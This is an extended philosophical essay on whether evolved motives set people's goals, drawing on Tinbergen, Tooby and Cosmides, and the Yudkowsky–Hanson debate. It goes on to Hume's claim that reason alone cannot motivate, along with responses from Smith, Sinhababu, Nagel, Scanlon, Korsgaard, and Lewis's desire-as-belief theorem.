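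Two years later the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided the field into four questions. For the woman's fear of the waves, the questions are what in her eyes and brain produces it, how it developed during her life (perhaps she nearly drowned at eight), how such fear has helped people survive, and how it evolved from the responses of earlier animals. Biologists usually call explanations by mechanism and development proximate, and explanations by survival value and evolutionary history ultimate. *Monozygotic and dizygotic twins' retrospective and current bereavement-related behaviors* applies this distinction to grief and treats the two kinds of explanation as compatible because they belong to different levels of analysis.

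The woman's own reason, that the boat will probably sink, is a proximate cause, as are her heartbeat and her childhood. The word "ultimate" is therefore misleading, because it suggests an ultimate aim, and the warbler may have no idea of winter.

### Executing adaptations

In 1992, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that individual organisms, including people, execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. An adaptation is a trait that selection shaped because it served some function. Fitness here is roughly an organism's success in getting copies of its genes into later generations, through its own offspring or through relatives. *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* (Tooby and Cosmides, 2015) describes the mind's adaptations as programs that take in information and regulate behaviour. Each program exists because of what it did for our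 ancestors, and it runs now whether or not it still does the same for us.

*Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, uses taste as its example. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce and vital, and people who liked them left more descendants. Ice cream contains more of both than anything our ancestors ate, and people like it all the more. Yudkowsky says that nobody deliberately trying to maximise their fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. He compares taste buds to a Phillips screwdriver, which won't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw just because its designer meant it to turn screws.

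Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, makes the same point about method, that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past. The human taste for sugar is therefore an adaptation whether or not it helps anyone today. He cites the anthropologist Robert Bailey's observations of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, which badly harmed their health. Bailey knew Efe who would walk four and a half hours to a village, work two hours for a twelve-hour supply, and walk back the same day. Heavy smokers also gave up chances to earn food and goods, and poorer men were less likely to obtain wives. Symons sees no reason to expect the hidden reproductive benefit that some researchers would look for here, since selection never had the chance to shape people's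 response to tobacco.

The Efe smokers clearly have goals, but spreading their genes isn't one of them. They plan a day's journey to get cannabis, and presumably they wouldn't set out if they heard the village had none.

The philosopher David Buller accused some evolutionary psychologists of forgetting this and treating evolutionary functions as unconscious motives. Hagen's *Response to Buller* reprints Buller's essay with comments. Buller criticizes how researchers interpreted the finding that women were more likely to have sex outside their relationship when they were ovulating. The researchers described the women's desire as the conscious expression of an unconscious motive to obtain better genes. Buller objects that this postulates a second person inside each woman, with plans of her own. A hormonal explanation avoids this problem because it describes the physical causes of a desire the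 woman already knows she has. Hagen, an evolutionary psychologist, accepts that inferring motives from functions in this way is a mistake, but denies that the mistake is common or central to the field. He suggests that writers often say "unconscious" only to set aside the question of what people intend.

Buller's most striking case comes from research on infanticide by the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson. Among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, a taboo forbade women to have sex from when they discovered a pregnancy until they had weaned the child, and some young couples killed the baby so that they could resume sex sooner. Daly and Wilson thought this conflicted with evolutionary theory. Buller replies that it looks paradoxical only if people want sex as a means to reproduction. If they want sex for its own sake, they may pursue it at the expense of reproduction, the function that explains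 why they want it. Hagen thinks the puzzle is why the desire for sex outweighed the desire to care for a child, and that Buller has missed it. Either way, sex and caring for a child were both final goals for these couples, and reproduction doesn't appear among their goals.

### The evolutionary–cognitive boundary

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued for a very sharp line between evolutionary history and what happens in a brain. His opponent was often the economist Robin Hanson, who explains much of human behaviour as signalling, or showing others that one has some desirable quality. In the comments on *Cynicism in Ev-Psych (and Econ?)* (Yudkowsky 2009), the two discussed the logician Raymond Smullyan, who wrote logic puzzles in informal language. Yudkowsky thought Smullyan did this because he wanted readers to understand the puzzles, and had enough status to get away with it. Hanson answered that humans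 evolved to do what signals high status and, where possible, to believe that they do it for nobler purposes. When pressed, he said he hadn't meant to deny that Smullyan wanted to be understood. He suspected that he was talking about more distal causes and Yudkowsky about more proximate ones.

Yudkowsky thought those terms were too weak because they suggest points along one chain. He wanted a sharp line because a brain can be expected to recompute what it originally computed when circumstances change, while natural selection takes many generations to respond to the same change. He therefore wanted people to distinguish "People are adapted to do X because it signaled Y" from "People do X because they expect it to signal Y". He counted unconscious expectations as expectations too, so the distinction doesn't depend on consciousness.

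He illustrated the difference with the hypothesis that managers are rude to subordinates to signal their higher status. This could mean that rudeness evolved because it once signalled status, though managers don't connect it in their minds with a wish for status. An experimenter might then find that men's rudeness to lower-status men varied with the number of desirable women watching, without the men realising it. People might also be just as rude when posting anonymously online, where nobody can credit them with status, or even ruder, because they would not have to fear for their reputations.

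The hypothesis could also mean that the manager currently wants people to think highly of him and uses rudeness, consciously or not, as a strategy to achieve this. In that case he should be rudest in front of those he most wants to impress, and he should have no such reason to be rude when he is anonymous. His style of rudeness should also follow local custom, as clothes and jewellery do, because different insults send different signals in different places.

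The contrast is useful but not clear-cut. Both versions allow an audience to make a difference, so an experimenter would have to find out which audience matters and why. Cultural variation wouldn't settle the question either. Tooby and Cosmides hold that many adaptations adjust their output to local conditions, so an evolved response could also vary from place to place.

Habits cause a more serious problem. Yudkowsky expected a brain to update what it had computed, but habits change slowly. A manager who learned to bark at people under a boss who rewarded it might still do so ten years later in a firm where it only makes him look insecure. His rudeness would not have adjusted to his new circumstances, even though evolution never specified it. Behaviour that fails to update may therefore come from an old adaptation or from old learning, and the experimenter would have to study its history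 to find out which.

A version of the devaluation test would at least show whether the manager is using rudeness as a strategy to gain status. The test would be to convince him that everyone in his new office regards rudeness as a mark of low rank. If he is using it strategically, he should become polite fairly quickly. If he doesn't, he may be executing an adaptation or a habit, or he may simply enjoy being rude.

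### What the grief study shows

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for the boundary was a 1989 study by Charles Crawford, Brenda Salter and Kerry Jang, in which adults in Canada judged how much parents would grieve for children who died at different ages. According to a commenter who had read the original paper, participants imagined that two sons or two daughters of different ages had died in a car accident, and chose the one the parent would grieve for more. The researchers turned these choices into a score for each of ten ages, from one day to 50 years. Imagined grief rose until just before adolescence and then fell.

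They compared this curve with reproductive value, which is roughly the number of children a person of a given age can still expect to have. It rises during childhood because an infant may not live to have any. Suppose that 60 of every 100 newborns reach the age of 15 and that each of those goes on to have five children. Then

value at birth = 0.6 × 5 = 3

value at 15 = 5

Now suppose that 99 in 100 survive and have two children each. The value is 1.98 at birth and 2 at 15, so the curve is almost flat throughout childhood. The curve for a population with high child mortality will look more like the first case, and the curve for a modern rich country more like the second.

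*An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*, from Read the Sequences, gives the results, which Yudkowsky took from Robert Wright's *The Moral Animal*. The grief curve correlated at 0.64 with the reproductive value of Canadians and at 0.92 with that of the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.) Yudkowsky inferred that parents don't grieve for the sake of reproductive value, even unconsciously. If they did, their grief would follow the Canadian curve. They care about their children for the children's own sake, and evolution explains why such minds exist.

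He reports the sample as N = 221, while the reader who described the method counted 436 participants. The correlation is calculated across only ten ages, so its security can't be judged from either number. With so few points, any two curves that rise and then fall are likely to correlate well. For instance, the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 and 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 correlate at 0.78, even though they peak at different ages. Anything else about children that grows for about ten years and then declines could also match the grief scores. Parents might grieve most for a child they have had time to know well and who still depends on them.

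Reproductive value also leaves out the burden and the effect of parental care, which one would expect to matter in the evolution of parents' feelings. And the !Kung may be a poor guide to our distant ancestors. One commenter pointed out that farmers had pushed them onto harsher land and that their diet and way of life had recently changed greatly.

The participants also weren't bereaved, and many may not have been parents, so they may have been reporting a shared idea of which deaths are most tragic. Yudkowsky's defence was that imagined grief guides a parent's behaviour, since the thought of losing a child makes her hold his hand near a road, whereas grief after the death comes too late to save him. That is a good reason to study what parents imagine, but it doesn't make other adults' guesses evidence about parents. He also believed the results fit closer studies of real grief. *When a child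 dies* (Littlefield and Rushton, 1986) is one study of people who had lost a child.

Hanson accepted that the result counted against the idea that parents smartly track reproductive value, but denied that it showed they care only for the child's own sake. There are possibilities between these two. Yudkowsky agreed that love might respond to things parents don't realise they are taking into account, such as a child's prospects in life, and said he was arguing against an ulterior motive that parents mentally represent. Another commenter suggested that parents might be calculating reproductive value, but with numbers that suited their ancestors. The correlation can't rule this out, because a calculation that never updates gives the same results as no calculation.

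Yudkowsky mentioned a better test in passing. He said he would be very disturbed to learn that parents generally felt no grief for a child they believed to be sterile. If grandchildren were the hidden goal, sterility would lower the child's value to the parents, as illness lowered the food's value to the rats. Few people who know a family with an infertile son or daughter would expect the parents to feel no grief for that child, and this everyday knowledge supports Yudkowsky's conclusion better than the 0.92 does.

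In another evolutionary account, *Grief Functions as an Honest Indicator of Commitment*, Winegard and colleagues propose that grief evolved partly because it burdens the mourner and is hard to fake, so it showed others how loyal a partner the mourner would be. *Evolutionizing grief* (2013) divides grief into mechanisms that promote reunion with a missing person and others that help the bereaved come to terms with a death. On any of these accounts, a widow who weeps alone can be weeping about her husband without trying to advertise her loyalty. Nesse (2005) imagines a world without grief. Vast suffering would disappear, but he observes that many people would find such a world inhuman, because they recognise that grief is connected to what their relationships mean to them.

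### Salamon's and Hanson's objections

Anna Salamon, later a founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, doubted that the boundary could be used to sort human motives. Her example was fear of heights, which humans evolved to acquire easily. Her own fear also depended partly on how dangerous she consciously believed a particular cliff to be, and partly on whether she had been hurt in a fall, even if she knew that this height was different and harmless. She asked whether the fear was a preference in its own right, a means to avoiding harm, or an evolved belief that she felt as an emotion.

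Yudkowsky answered that Salamon had shown the human system to be messy, but not that human messiness was hard to distinguish from the evolutionary kind. Salamon agreed that the two processes were distinct, but doubted that each motive belonged to only one of them. In a deliberately exaggerated comparison, she said that you can draw a sharp line between yourself up to thirty seconds ago and yourself since then, but your motive for reading a comment may not belong to either period alone.

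A motive can have parts with different histories, and an experimenter can test them separately, so that choice is unnecessary here. The experimenter could put up a strong railing and see how much of the fear disappears. The part that disappears depended on a belief about danger. The rest may be evolved or left over from an old fall, and comparing people who have fallen with people who haven't would help separate those possibilities. The result would describe several influences on one fear, and Salamon would be right that no single label fits it.

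Hanson's objection was more practical. He thought most actions owed a good deal to all three of the strategies that evolution encoded in our genes, those the brain computes consciously and those it computes unconsciously. We often don't know how much each contributes, so he wanted general words that leave that question open. Yudkowsky offered "optimize", as in "rudeness is optimized to signal high status", but asked how anyone could test such a claim. It doesn't even predict whether anonymity will make people more or less rude until somebody specifies how the signalling produced the rudeness. Hanson replied that strongly wanting to tell the hypotheses apart doesn't give us the evidence to do it. Yudkowsky said he could keep two hypotheses separate in his mind without yet knowing which was true.

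Hanson can reasonably use general terms when the evidence is thin. But anyone who wants to know what a person's goals are needs a more specific account, because the two hypotheses differ on what those goals are.

### "I don't want to die"

The woman on the quay may well have been frightened when she said this. Her fear has an evolutionary history, but that doesn't mean she was trying to do what evolution favoured. Suppose she is sixty, has no children and isn't helping to raise anyone else's. She has six nieces, and each would have one more child if she inherited a share of her aunt's money. A niece's child carries on average an eighth of the woman's genes through common descent, so the woman's death would add 6 × ⅛ = 0.75 of a full set of her genes to the next generation, and her survival would add nothing. If she wanted to spread her genes, she would get into the boat.

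Her goal is to stay alive, not necessarily to get rid of her fear. If she only wanted to stop being afraid, a pill that calmed her before she boarded would suit her as well as staying ashore, and it would let her see the other side of the bay. She would presumably refuse it, because it wouldn't make the waves any less dangerous. But this test doesn't show how she came to want to live or what sustains that goal. She may want to live because she enjoys her life, and Galef's defender can say that without such enjoyment she would never have cared about drowning.

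Strictly, her motivating reason is that the boat would probably sink, not that she doesn't want to die. If the boat is as unsafe as she thinks, this is also a normative reason, though philosophers disagree about what makes it one. On desire-based theories, it counts in favour of staying ashore because staying would achieve something she wants, while on value-based theories it counts because her life is worth preserving. On other occasions, her wish to live can itself be a consideration she acts on. For example, she might take it into account, while entirely calm, when filling in a hospital form about whether doctors should try to resuscitate her.

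The courier could say the same words on his icy bridge, but only for the sake of the letters. The woman wants to live for its own sake, or for the sake of other things in her life. Whether she has grounds to distrust this wish because it evolved is a separate question, about justification. If her friend calls up from the boat that she only feels that way because of natural selection, she can agree and still give the waves as her reason.

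## Hume's argument that reason alone sets no goal

The waves gave the woman on the quay a reason to stay ashore because she wanted to live. A passenger who didn't care whether she drowned could see the same waves, form the same opinion of the boat and still climb in. Hume thought that all action depends on caring in this way. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. If he was right, nobody can reason their way to a final goal without already wanting something. Galef's claim sounds like a modern version of Hume's, but it is stronger because his passions include some that people hardly feel.

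### The argument in the *Treatise*

By "reason" Hume means the ability to discover what is true, and he thinks it works in only two ways. We can demonstrate relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or learn from experience what causes what. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. All reasoning either demonstrates relations between ideas or discovers causes and effects.
2. Demonstration affects what we do only by helping us to judge causes and effects.
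3. Knowing that one thing causes another doesn't move us if we are indifferent to both.
4. Discovering the connection can't by itself end our indifference.
5. So reason alone never moves us to act.
6. Only a contrary impulse could hold back a passion, and reason alone produces no impulse.
7. So reason alone never opposes a passion.

Hume illustrates step 2 with a merchant who adds up his account with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2006) gives a more recent example for step 3. You can judge that an antibiotic is the best cure for an infection and still do nothing about it. You might take it if you believed you had the infection and either wanted to be cured or judged that you ought to treat the infection for your own good. Hume has to exclude the possibility that this judgement about what you ought to do could move you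 without a desire to be cured.

Step 1 rules out reasoning about what counts in favour of an action only by leaving such judgements off its list. When the woman in the earlier example thought that her promise counted in favour of going to the drainage meeting, she was neither doing sums nor working out causes. If she was still reasoning, step 1 is false.

Hume also argues that reason can't contradict a passion, because only representations can be true or false. He calls a passion an "original existence", meaning that it doesn't represent anything else. His anger, he says, no more refers to another object than his thirst or his being more than five feet tall does.

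Hume compares being angry to being more than five feet tall, which is a strange comparison because people are usually angry with someone about something, while height isn't about anything. But even if passions represent nothing, it follows only that reason can't refute them. Reason might still produce them, just as working through a long proof can give a student a headache even though a headache is neither true nor false.

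### Calm passions

Hume thinks we act because some passion keeps us from being indifferent. In *Of liberty and necessity*, he counts desire and aversion as passions, along with grief, joy, hope and fear. Some passions are violent, such as the resentment he feels when someone injures him, but calm passions "produce little emotion in the mind", and we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. His examples of calm passions include benevolence, the love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for what is good.

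Hume uses the calm passions to explain why people think reason can move them. Reasoning and the calm passions seldom produce any noticeable feeling, so people mistake these passions for reason. A man who longs for a drink but refuses it because he is worried about his liver may say that reason has overcome passion, but Hume would say that a calm passion has overcome a violent one. He would also say that people who manage this regularly have what we call strength of mind.

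The American philosopher David Lewis made the same point about Hume's vocabulary in *Desire as belief II* (1999), where he remarks that Hume's passions are "sometimes none too passionate" and suggests calling all of them desires. In *Desire as belief* (1999), Lewis imagines that you are voting on whom your department should hire. Neiss is an old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You grit your teeth and vote for Meane, because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. An opponent of Hume would say that your belief defeated your desire. Lewis replies that you have two desires. Your desire to have Neiss as a colleague is warm, since the thought of it pleases you, while your desire to hire the best candidate is cold. He adds that nobody ever said only warm desires can move us.

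Galef comes close to saying so in step 3, which is that caring about an outcome means feeling positively or negatively about it. But Lewis is right about Hume, who concluded that action requires a passion and allowed that a passion might involve hardly any feeling.

Some of what Hume wrote fits Galef's view better. He says calm passions produce little emotion, rather than none. He also says that when we expect pain or pleasure from something, we "feel a consequent emotion of aversion or propensity", and that this emotion moves us. However, he doesn't trace every passion to expected pleasure. When someone injures him, he wants that person to suffer "independent of all considerations of pleasure and advantage to myself".

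The calm passions also create a difficulty for Hume. If a Humean can infer a calm passion whenever someone acts without much feeling, the theory is as hard to test as the economic theory Sen criticised. To avoid this, a Humean needs evidence of a person's desires other than her actions.

### Direction of fit

Michael Smith, who also replied to Hursthouse about the grieving widower, argued in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) that desire is part of having a goal. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, calls him the most prominent contemporary defender of the Humean view.

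Smith relied on a difference between beliefs and desires that philosophers call direction of fit. They often explain it with an example Elizabeth Anscombe gave in 1957. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists have butter on them but the man bought margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought and the detective's is in what he wrote. A belief is like the detective's list because it should match the world. A desire is like the shopper's list because it moves a person to make the world match it.

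Smith explained it by how the two states behave. Suppose two farmers see that a gate is open. One believed it was shut, and his belief tends to disappear when he looks. The other wanted it shut, and his desire tends to persist and make him walk over and shut it. Smith's argument is then short:

1. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit.
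3. To be in a state that the world has to fit is to have a desire.
4. So anyone who acts for a reason has a desire.

None of these steps mentions feeling. Smith denied that desires are essentially feelings, and the second farmer might shut the gate without feeling anything. If the argument succeeds, it supports Hume but not Galef.

One problem is that real beliefs and desires don't always behave like the farmers'. A football fan may still believe that his team is the best in the country after every defeat, but that doesn't turn his belief into a desire. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) restates a standard objection to Smith's analysis and proposes a normative understanding of direction of fit, based roughly on how beliefs and desires ought to behave. The fan's state would then still be a belief, because it ought to change when the league table shows that he is wrong. But a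 state that ought to lead someone to change the world might not do so, and Smith was trying to explain what does move people.

His opponents also ask whether one state could have both directions of fit. The woman's conviction that she ought to go to the meeting would disappear if she learned that she had never promised, and until then it disposes her to go. Smith replies that a depressed person may still be convinced that she ought to go but no longer be moved at all, so the conviction and the motive must be separate. This shows that the conviction doesn't always move people, but it could still be enough to move someone who isn't depressed, just as striking a dry match is enough to light it even though striking a wet one isn't.

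Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that people who pursue a goal have a desire, not where that desire came from. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith in the same journal, argued that he had failed to highlight the central issue between the two sides. Smith himself thinks that believing an action is right can give a rational person a new desire to do it. Sinhababu (2018), in *Précis of Humean Nature*, says that Smith should therefore be seen as "betraying Hume to the Kantians". If beliefs about reasons can create and remove desires, reason controls the passions, contrary to Hume's view.

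### A stronger Humean theory

Neil Sinhababu, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, wants a theory that rules this out. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) claims first that action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, but no other mental states. He also claims that reasoning can change what someone desires only if it starts from another desire. A hungry man who believes there is a café round the corner can reason his way to wanting to go there. On Sinhababu's theory, reasoning from beliefs alone could not have given him any desire.

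Sinhababu presents these claims as truths about human psychology, and he thinks other kinds of agent might work differently. He therefore needs evidence, which he looks for in the effects of desire other than action. If you walk hungry into a kitchen and there is a coconut cream pie on the table, you notice the pie and not the grain of the wood. You are pleased to hear that you can have some and displeased to hear that you can't. Seeing or vividly imagining the pie strengthens all these effects. Sinhababu borrows much of this picture from Schroeder, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Humean Nature* points out, though he doesn't accept Schroeder's whole theory. These effects give him the independent test that the calm passions lacked, because we can look for pleasure, displeasure and attention as well as action.

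He also distinguishes two kinds of desire. Someone with a positive desire, such as for a good meal, feels delight when she expects to satisfy it and disappointment when she doesn't. Someone with an aversion, such as to missing a flight, feels relief when she expects to avoid it and anxiety when she doesn't. He uses this distinction to explain the feeling of obligation, which opponents of Hume have often said is quite unlike desire.

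In his example, a teacher has promised to return his students' papers the next day, and friends invite him to a party. He stays in to mark the papers and says he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do. In one version, he is tempted because the party seems exciting and marking seems dreary, but the thought of facing his students with nothing to hand back makes him anxious. Sinhababu says this is how an aversion to breaking promises would feel.

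In the other version, the teacher never seriously considers going to the party, and what keeps him at his desk feels weaker than what draws him to his friends. Sinhababu's explanation is that the teacher doesn't vividly imagine breaking his obligation, because the idea is too abstract to picture easily and a reliable man doesn't dwell on failing. Sinhababu compares this to being offered $100 for his own family if he jumps from a fourth-floor window. He would refuse calmly, without picturing the fall. If a billionaire offered to give Doctors Without Borders $100 million for the same jump, Sinhababu would have to think about it, and he would feel afraid.

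Hume had noticed this effect of vividness in a story from ancient Athens. Themistocles secretly planned to burn the ships of the other Greek states, but told the Athenians only that his plan would greatly benefit them. Aristides, the one man allowed to hear the plan, reported that it was advantageous but unjust, and the Athenians voted it down. Hume thought they might have voted differently if they had been able to picture the advantage instead of having only a general idea of it, so the vote didn't prove that they loved justice intensely.

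The woman with the drainage meeting resembles the teacher who never wavers. If Sinhababu is right, she should feel anxious when her car won't start and relieved when a neighbour offers her a lift. It would count against his theory if she felt nothing no matter what happened. But he allows that she may feel nothing as she walks to the hall, because a desire can motivate someone at one time and cause feelings at another. For example, his own aversion to being naked in public makes him get dressed each morning without feeling anything, but vividly imagining being naked in public upsets him even when he doesn't need to do anything about it.

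Opponents can say that the belief that one ought to keep a promise causes the anxiety as well as the action. Sinhababu replies that opponents already need aversions to explain why a man surrounded by bees feels anxious and moves away. Since aversions can also explain the teacher's anxiety and action, he sees no reason to add beliefs that work like aversions. This is a good reason to prefer his theory where both fit the facts equally well, but the anxiety shows only that the teacher has an aversion now, which he might have acquired years ago by becoming convinced that promises matter.

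### Prudence and motivated desires

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), accepted that a desire is present whenever someone acts intentionally, but denied that the desire always comes first. Hunger comes over us, but other desires, which Nagel called motivated desires, result from deciding that we have a reason to do something.

Prudence was one of Nagel's main examples. A man of thirty might start paying into a pension because he will need money at seventy. He feels no longing for the money now, and he can't yet suffer from the poverty he is guarding against. On Nagel's view, his future needs move him because he sees himself as one person who lasts through time, with the present as just one stage among others. A reason he will have at seventy therefore gives him a reason to prepare now. We can say that he wants to provide for his old age, but for Nagel this desire follows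 from the fact that his future needs move him and doesn't explain why they do.

The Humean answer is that the man already cares about his future. This concern is a calm passion, like the love of life and general appetite for good that Hume describes, so we shouldn't expect him to feel a longing. A second man of thirty might have the same beliefs about old age and spend everything. The Humean would say that the second man cares less about his later life. Nagel could reply that the second man hasn't fully accepted that the old man will be him. Both explanations fit what the two men do, but the Humean can also predict that the saver will be upset to hear that his pension fund has collapsed.

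Sinhababu concentrates on a case from Stephen Darwall, whose view is similar to Nagel's, because it is more vivid. Roberta grows up comfortably and knows only vaguely that there is suffering somewhere. At university she watches a film about textile workers in the southern United States. Many of them have lung disease, and their employers have crushed their attempts to form a union. She is shocked and decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks awareness of the workers' suffering moved her, without any earlier desire to relieve suffering.

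Sinhababu thinks Roberta's shock is evidence of an earlier desire. People feel displeasure when they learn that something they are averse to is more common than they thought, so Roberta was probably already averse to suffering but hadn't thought much about it because nothing had brought it to mind. Similarly, Sinhababu strongly wants his mother to stay safe, but he seldom thinks about it because he believes she is. He also imagines a man called Pinkerton, who understands the film as well as Roberta does but dislikes working-class people. After watching it, Pinkerton looks for a job helping management break the union.

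Pinkerton's example shows that the film and an accurate picture of the workers' lives aren't enough to produce Roberta's motive, but it doesn't show that the missing element is a desire. Sinhababu acknowledges that opponents who think some other mental state is decisive could use the same example, and Darwall might say that Pinkerton doesn't recognise suffering as a reason to help. Roberta's shock shows that she minds the suffering as she watches, but she could have begun to mind it only then. To find out whether she already minded suffering, we would need evidence from before the film, such as whether seeing an animal in pain had upset her as a child.

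### Desires as responses to reasons

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Thomas Scanlon goes further than Nagel and denies that every action involves a desire in the ordinary sense. He thinks you desire something, roughly, when your attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to count in its favour. Someone who has to tell a friend bad news may have no desire of this kind. She tells him because she sees a reason to, and Scanlon thinks seeing a reason is what moves people even when they do have a desire.

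Sinhababu replies that people who say they have "no desire" to do something usually mean that they have no positive desire. The woman with the bad news is averse both to leaving her friend in ignorance and to making him unhappy, but the first aversion is stronger. He argues that this also explains why she finds it unpleasant to tell him, whereas Scanlon's theory doesn't explain why acting on a reason should be unpleasant.

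This is less convincing than his account of the tempted teacher. The unpleasantness comes from the thought of her friend's distress, which is a reason against telling him. It is good evidence for the aversion she acted against, but Scanlon could accept that aversion and still say that a judgement moved her to speak. Sinhababu needs evidence that she would also be uneasy about keeping quiet. Most people probably would be, but the bad news case doesn't show it.

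Scanlon's other objection is that we don't always decide by weighing desires. The head of a philosophy department may notice that one official decision would make his life easier, but give this no weight. Sinhababu explains this by an aversion to letting personal interests settle official decisions. Because the department head knows how strong his aversion is, the selfish option seems unavailable to him, and people don't weigh options they know they can't have.

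Scanlon anticipated a reply like this and objected that a desire about one's other desires is just one more desire, so it has no authority to rule the others out. Sinhababu answers that he only wants to explain how the man deliberates, and that the aversion can explain this without having any authority. That seems right as an account of what moves the man, but it leaves open whether he is right to ignore his own interests, which is a question about normative reasons.

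### The Kantian reply

*A Defence of a Humean View of Motivation* (1999) uses the term "Kantian" for the view that beliefs alone can be the original source of prudential and moral motivation. Christine Korsgaard defended this possibility in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986). She distinguished two doubts about whether reason can guide action. The first is about content, or whether reason requires anything except taking the means to our ends. The second is about motivation, or whether reason could move us even if it did require more. She argued that the second doubt depends on the first.

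Her argument starts from a requirement that Humeans accept, that a practical reason must be able to move a rational person. But rage, grief, exhaustion or depression can stop reasons from moving someone. A man who wants to live, and knows that an operation would save him, may be too frightened to go to hospital. We say that he is being irrational, not that he has no reason to have the operation. In the same way, if a moral argument doesn't move someone, that person may be failing to respond to a good reason. To show that the argument gives no reason, Hume would first have to show that reason has no bearing on ends. He assumes this in step 1 of his argument, where he lists only two kinds of reasoning.

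Korsgaard's reply works against anyone who argues from the fact that a moral conviction failed to move somebody. It doesn't show that conviction alone has ever moved anybody. A Humean like Sinhababu can agree that a purely rational motive is possible and still say that human minds don't have one. Korsgaard and others have also objected that the Humean theory leaves no room for the self, as if desires pushed a person around. Sinhababu (2013), in *Desire's Explanations*, replied that all an agent's desires are part of the self, so the decisions they cause are the self's own.

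Kant himself gave feeling a place in moral action. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he wrote that respect is a feeling that reason produces, not one we receive from outside. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he argued that this feeling follows from a judgement. On his account, recognising that the moral law applies to us painfully humbles our high opinion of ourselves and makes us respect the law.

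Hume would say that Kant had mistaken a calm passion for reason. Sinhababu would add that respect for duty feels much like other aversions, with the usual anxiety and relief. But Kant could accept this, because respect could have a special cause, as he claims, and still feel like something more familiar. The best evidence for Kant would be someone who came to accept a new duty through argument alone, and then acted on it without already wanting to do what was right. Such a person would be hard to find, because most children learn to want to do right long before anyone offers them an argument.

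### Lewis's theorem

In 1988 Lewis used mathematics to try to refute one version of the anti-Humean view, which he called the desire-as-belief thesis. It holds that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it would be good. If it were true, a rational person who became convinced that hiring Meane would be good would have to want Meane hired.

Let A be "Meane gets the job" and Å be "it would be good if Meane got the job". Let P be the probability you give to a statement, and V be how much you desire it to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis is that, whatever evidence you have,

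V(A) = P(Å)

Lewis also assumed that finding out that A is true doesn't change how desirable you think A is. Later writers call this assumption invariance. Now suppose you learn that Meane has got the job. According to the thesis, your desire for A must now equal the probability of Å given A, written P(Å | A). According to invariance, your desire is the same as before. So the two probabilities must be equal:

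P(Å) = P(Å | A)

A (Meane got the job) and Å (it would be good if Meane did) must be independent, so that learning whether Meane got the job would give you no evidence about whether it would be good. But new evidence can end that independence. Suppose you start by thinking that the four combinations of A and Å being true or false are equally likely. Then someone on the appointments committee, who can't reveal the details, tells you truthfully that at least one of the two is true. This rules out the possibility that both are false and leaves the other three equally likely.

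| | Before | After learning "A or Å" |
|---|---|---|
| A and Å | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A but not Å | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Å but not A | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 |
| P(Å) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| P(Å given A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Before the news, both probabilities were 1/2. Afterwards, Å is true in two of the three remaining possibilities, so its probability is 2/3. But A is also true in two of them, and Å is true in only one of those, so the probability of Å given A is still 1/2. The thesis now implies that you should desire A to degree 2/3, but only to degree 1/2 if you learned A. By invariance, learning A should not change how much you desire it. Lewis would not give up the standard rule for updating probabilities, so he rejected the thesis.

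### Replies to Lewis

Hájek and Pettit (2004) noticed in *Desire Beyond Belief* that Lewis keeps Å fixed while your state of mind changes. "It would be good if Meane got the job" might instead work like "I am hungry", whose meaning depends on who is speaking. On a view that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, someone who calls a thing good is reporting that she approves of it. As the news changes your attitudes, the sentence could then express a different statement, whose probability still matches your desire.

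Lewis had foreseen this and thought it too easy. For almost any degree of desire, you can find some statement with the same probability, but that gives you no reason to think the statement is about objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that a solution can be easy and still succeed. Their reply shows that the theorem doesn't rule out every connection between belief and desire. But the subjectivist version is little use to someone who thinks reason can set goals, because a belief that you approve of something is about an attitude you already have.

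They also describe a version that depends on the agent's probabilities and not on her approval. Suppose the right action for a doctor is the one that maximises expected good by her own estimates of what each drug will do. What "right" means for her then changes as she learns more, so her desire to do something could always match her belief that it is right. This avoids the theorem without making goodness depend on her attitudes. However, it assumes that she will desire the action with the most expected good, and a Humean would want that desire explained.

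*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) separates facts about what happens from facts about what is good. If you treat the two as independent, learning that Meane got the job leaves the probability of Å at 1/2, and both the thesis and invariance hold. The committee member's news caused trouble because it combined a fact about the appointment with a judgement about its value. Bradley and List argue that we should expect such news to change our evaluations, so we no longer have good reason to insist on invariance.

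They admit that we can't always keep the two kinds of fact apart. For instance, whether it would be good to hire Meane depends partly on how Meane would treat the students. They think the thesis is most defensible when it applies only to complete descriptions of the non-evaluative facts. This restricted version is enough to show that the thesis isn't contradictory, but people rarely want anything so completely specified.

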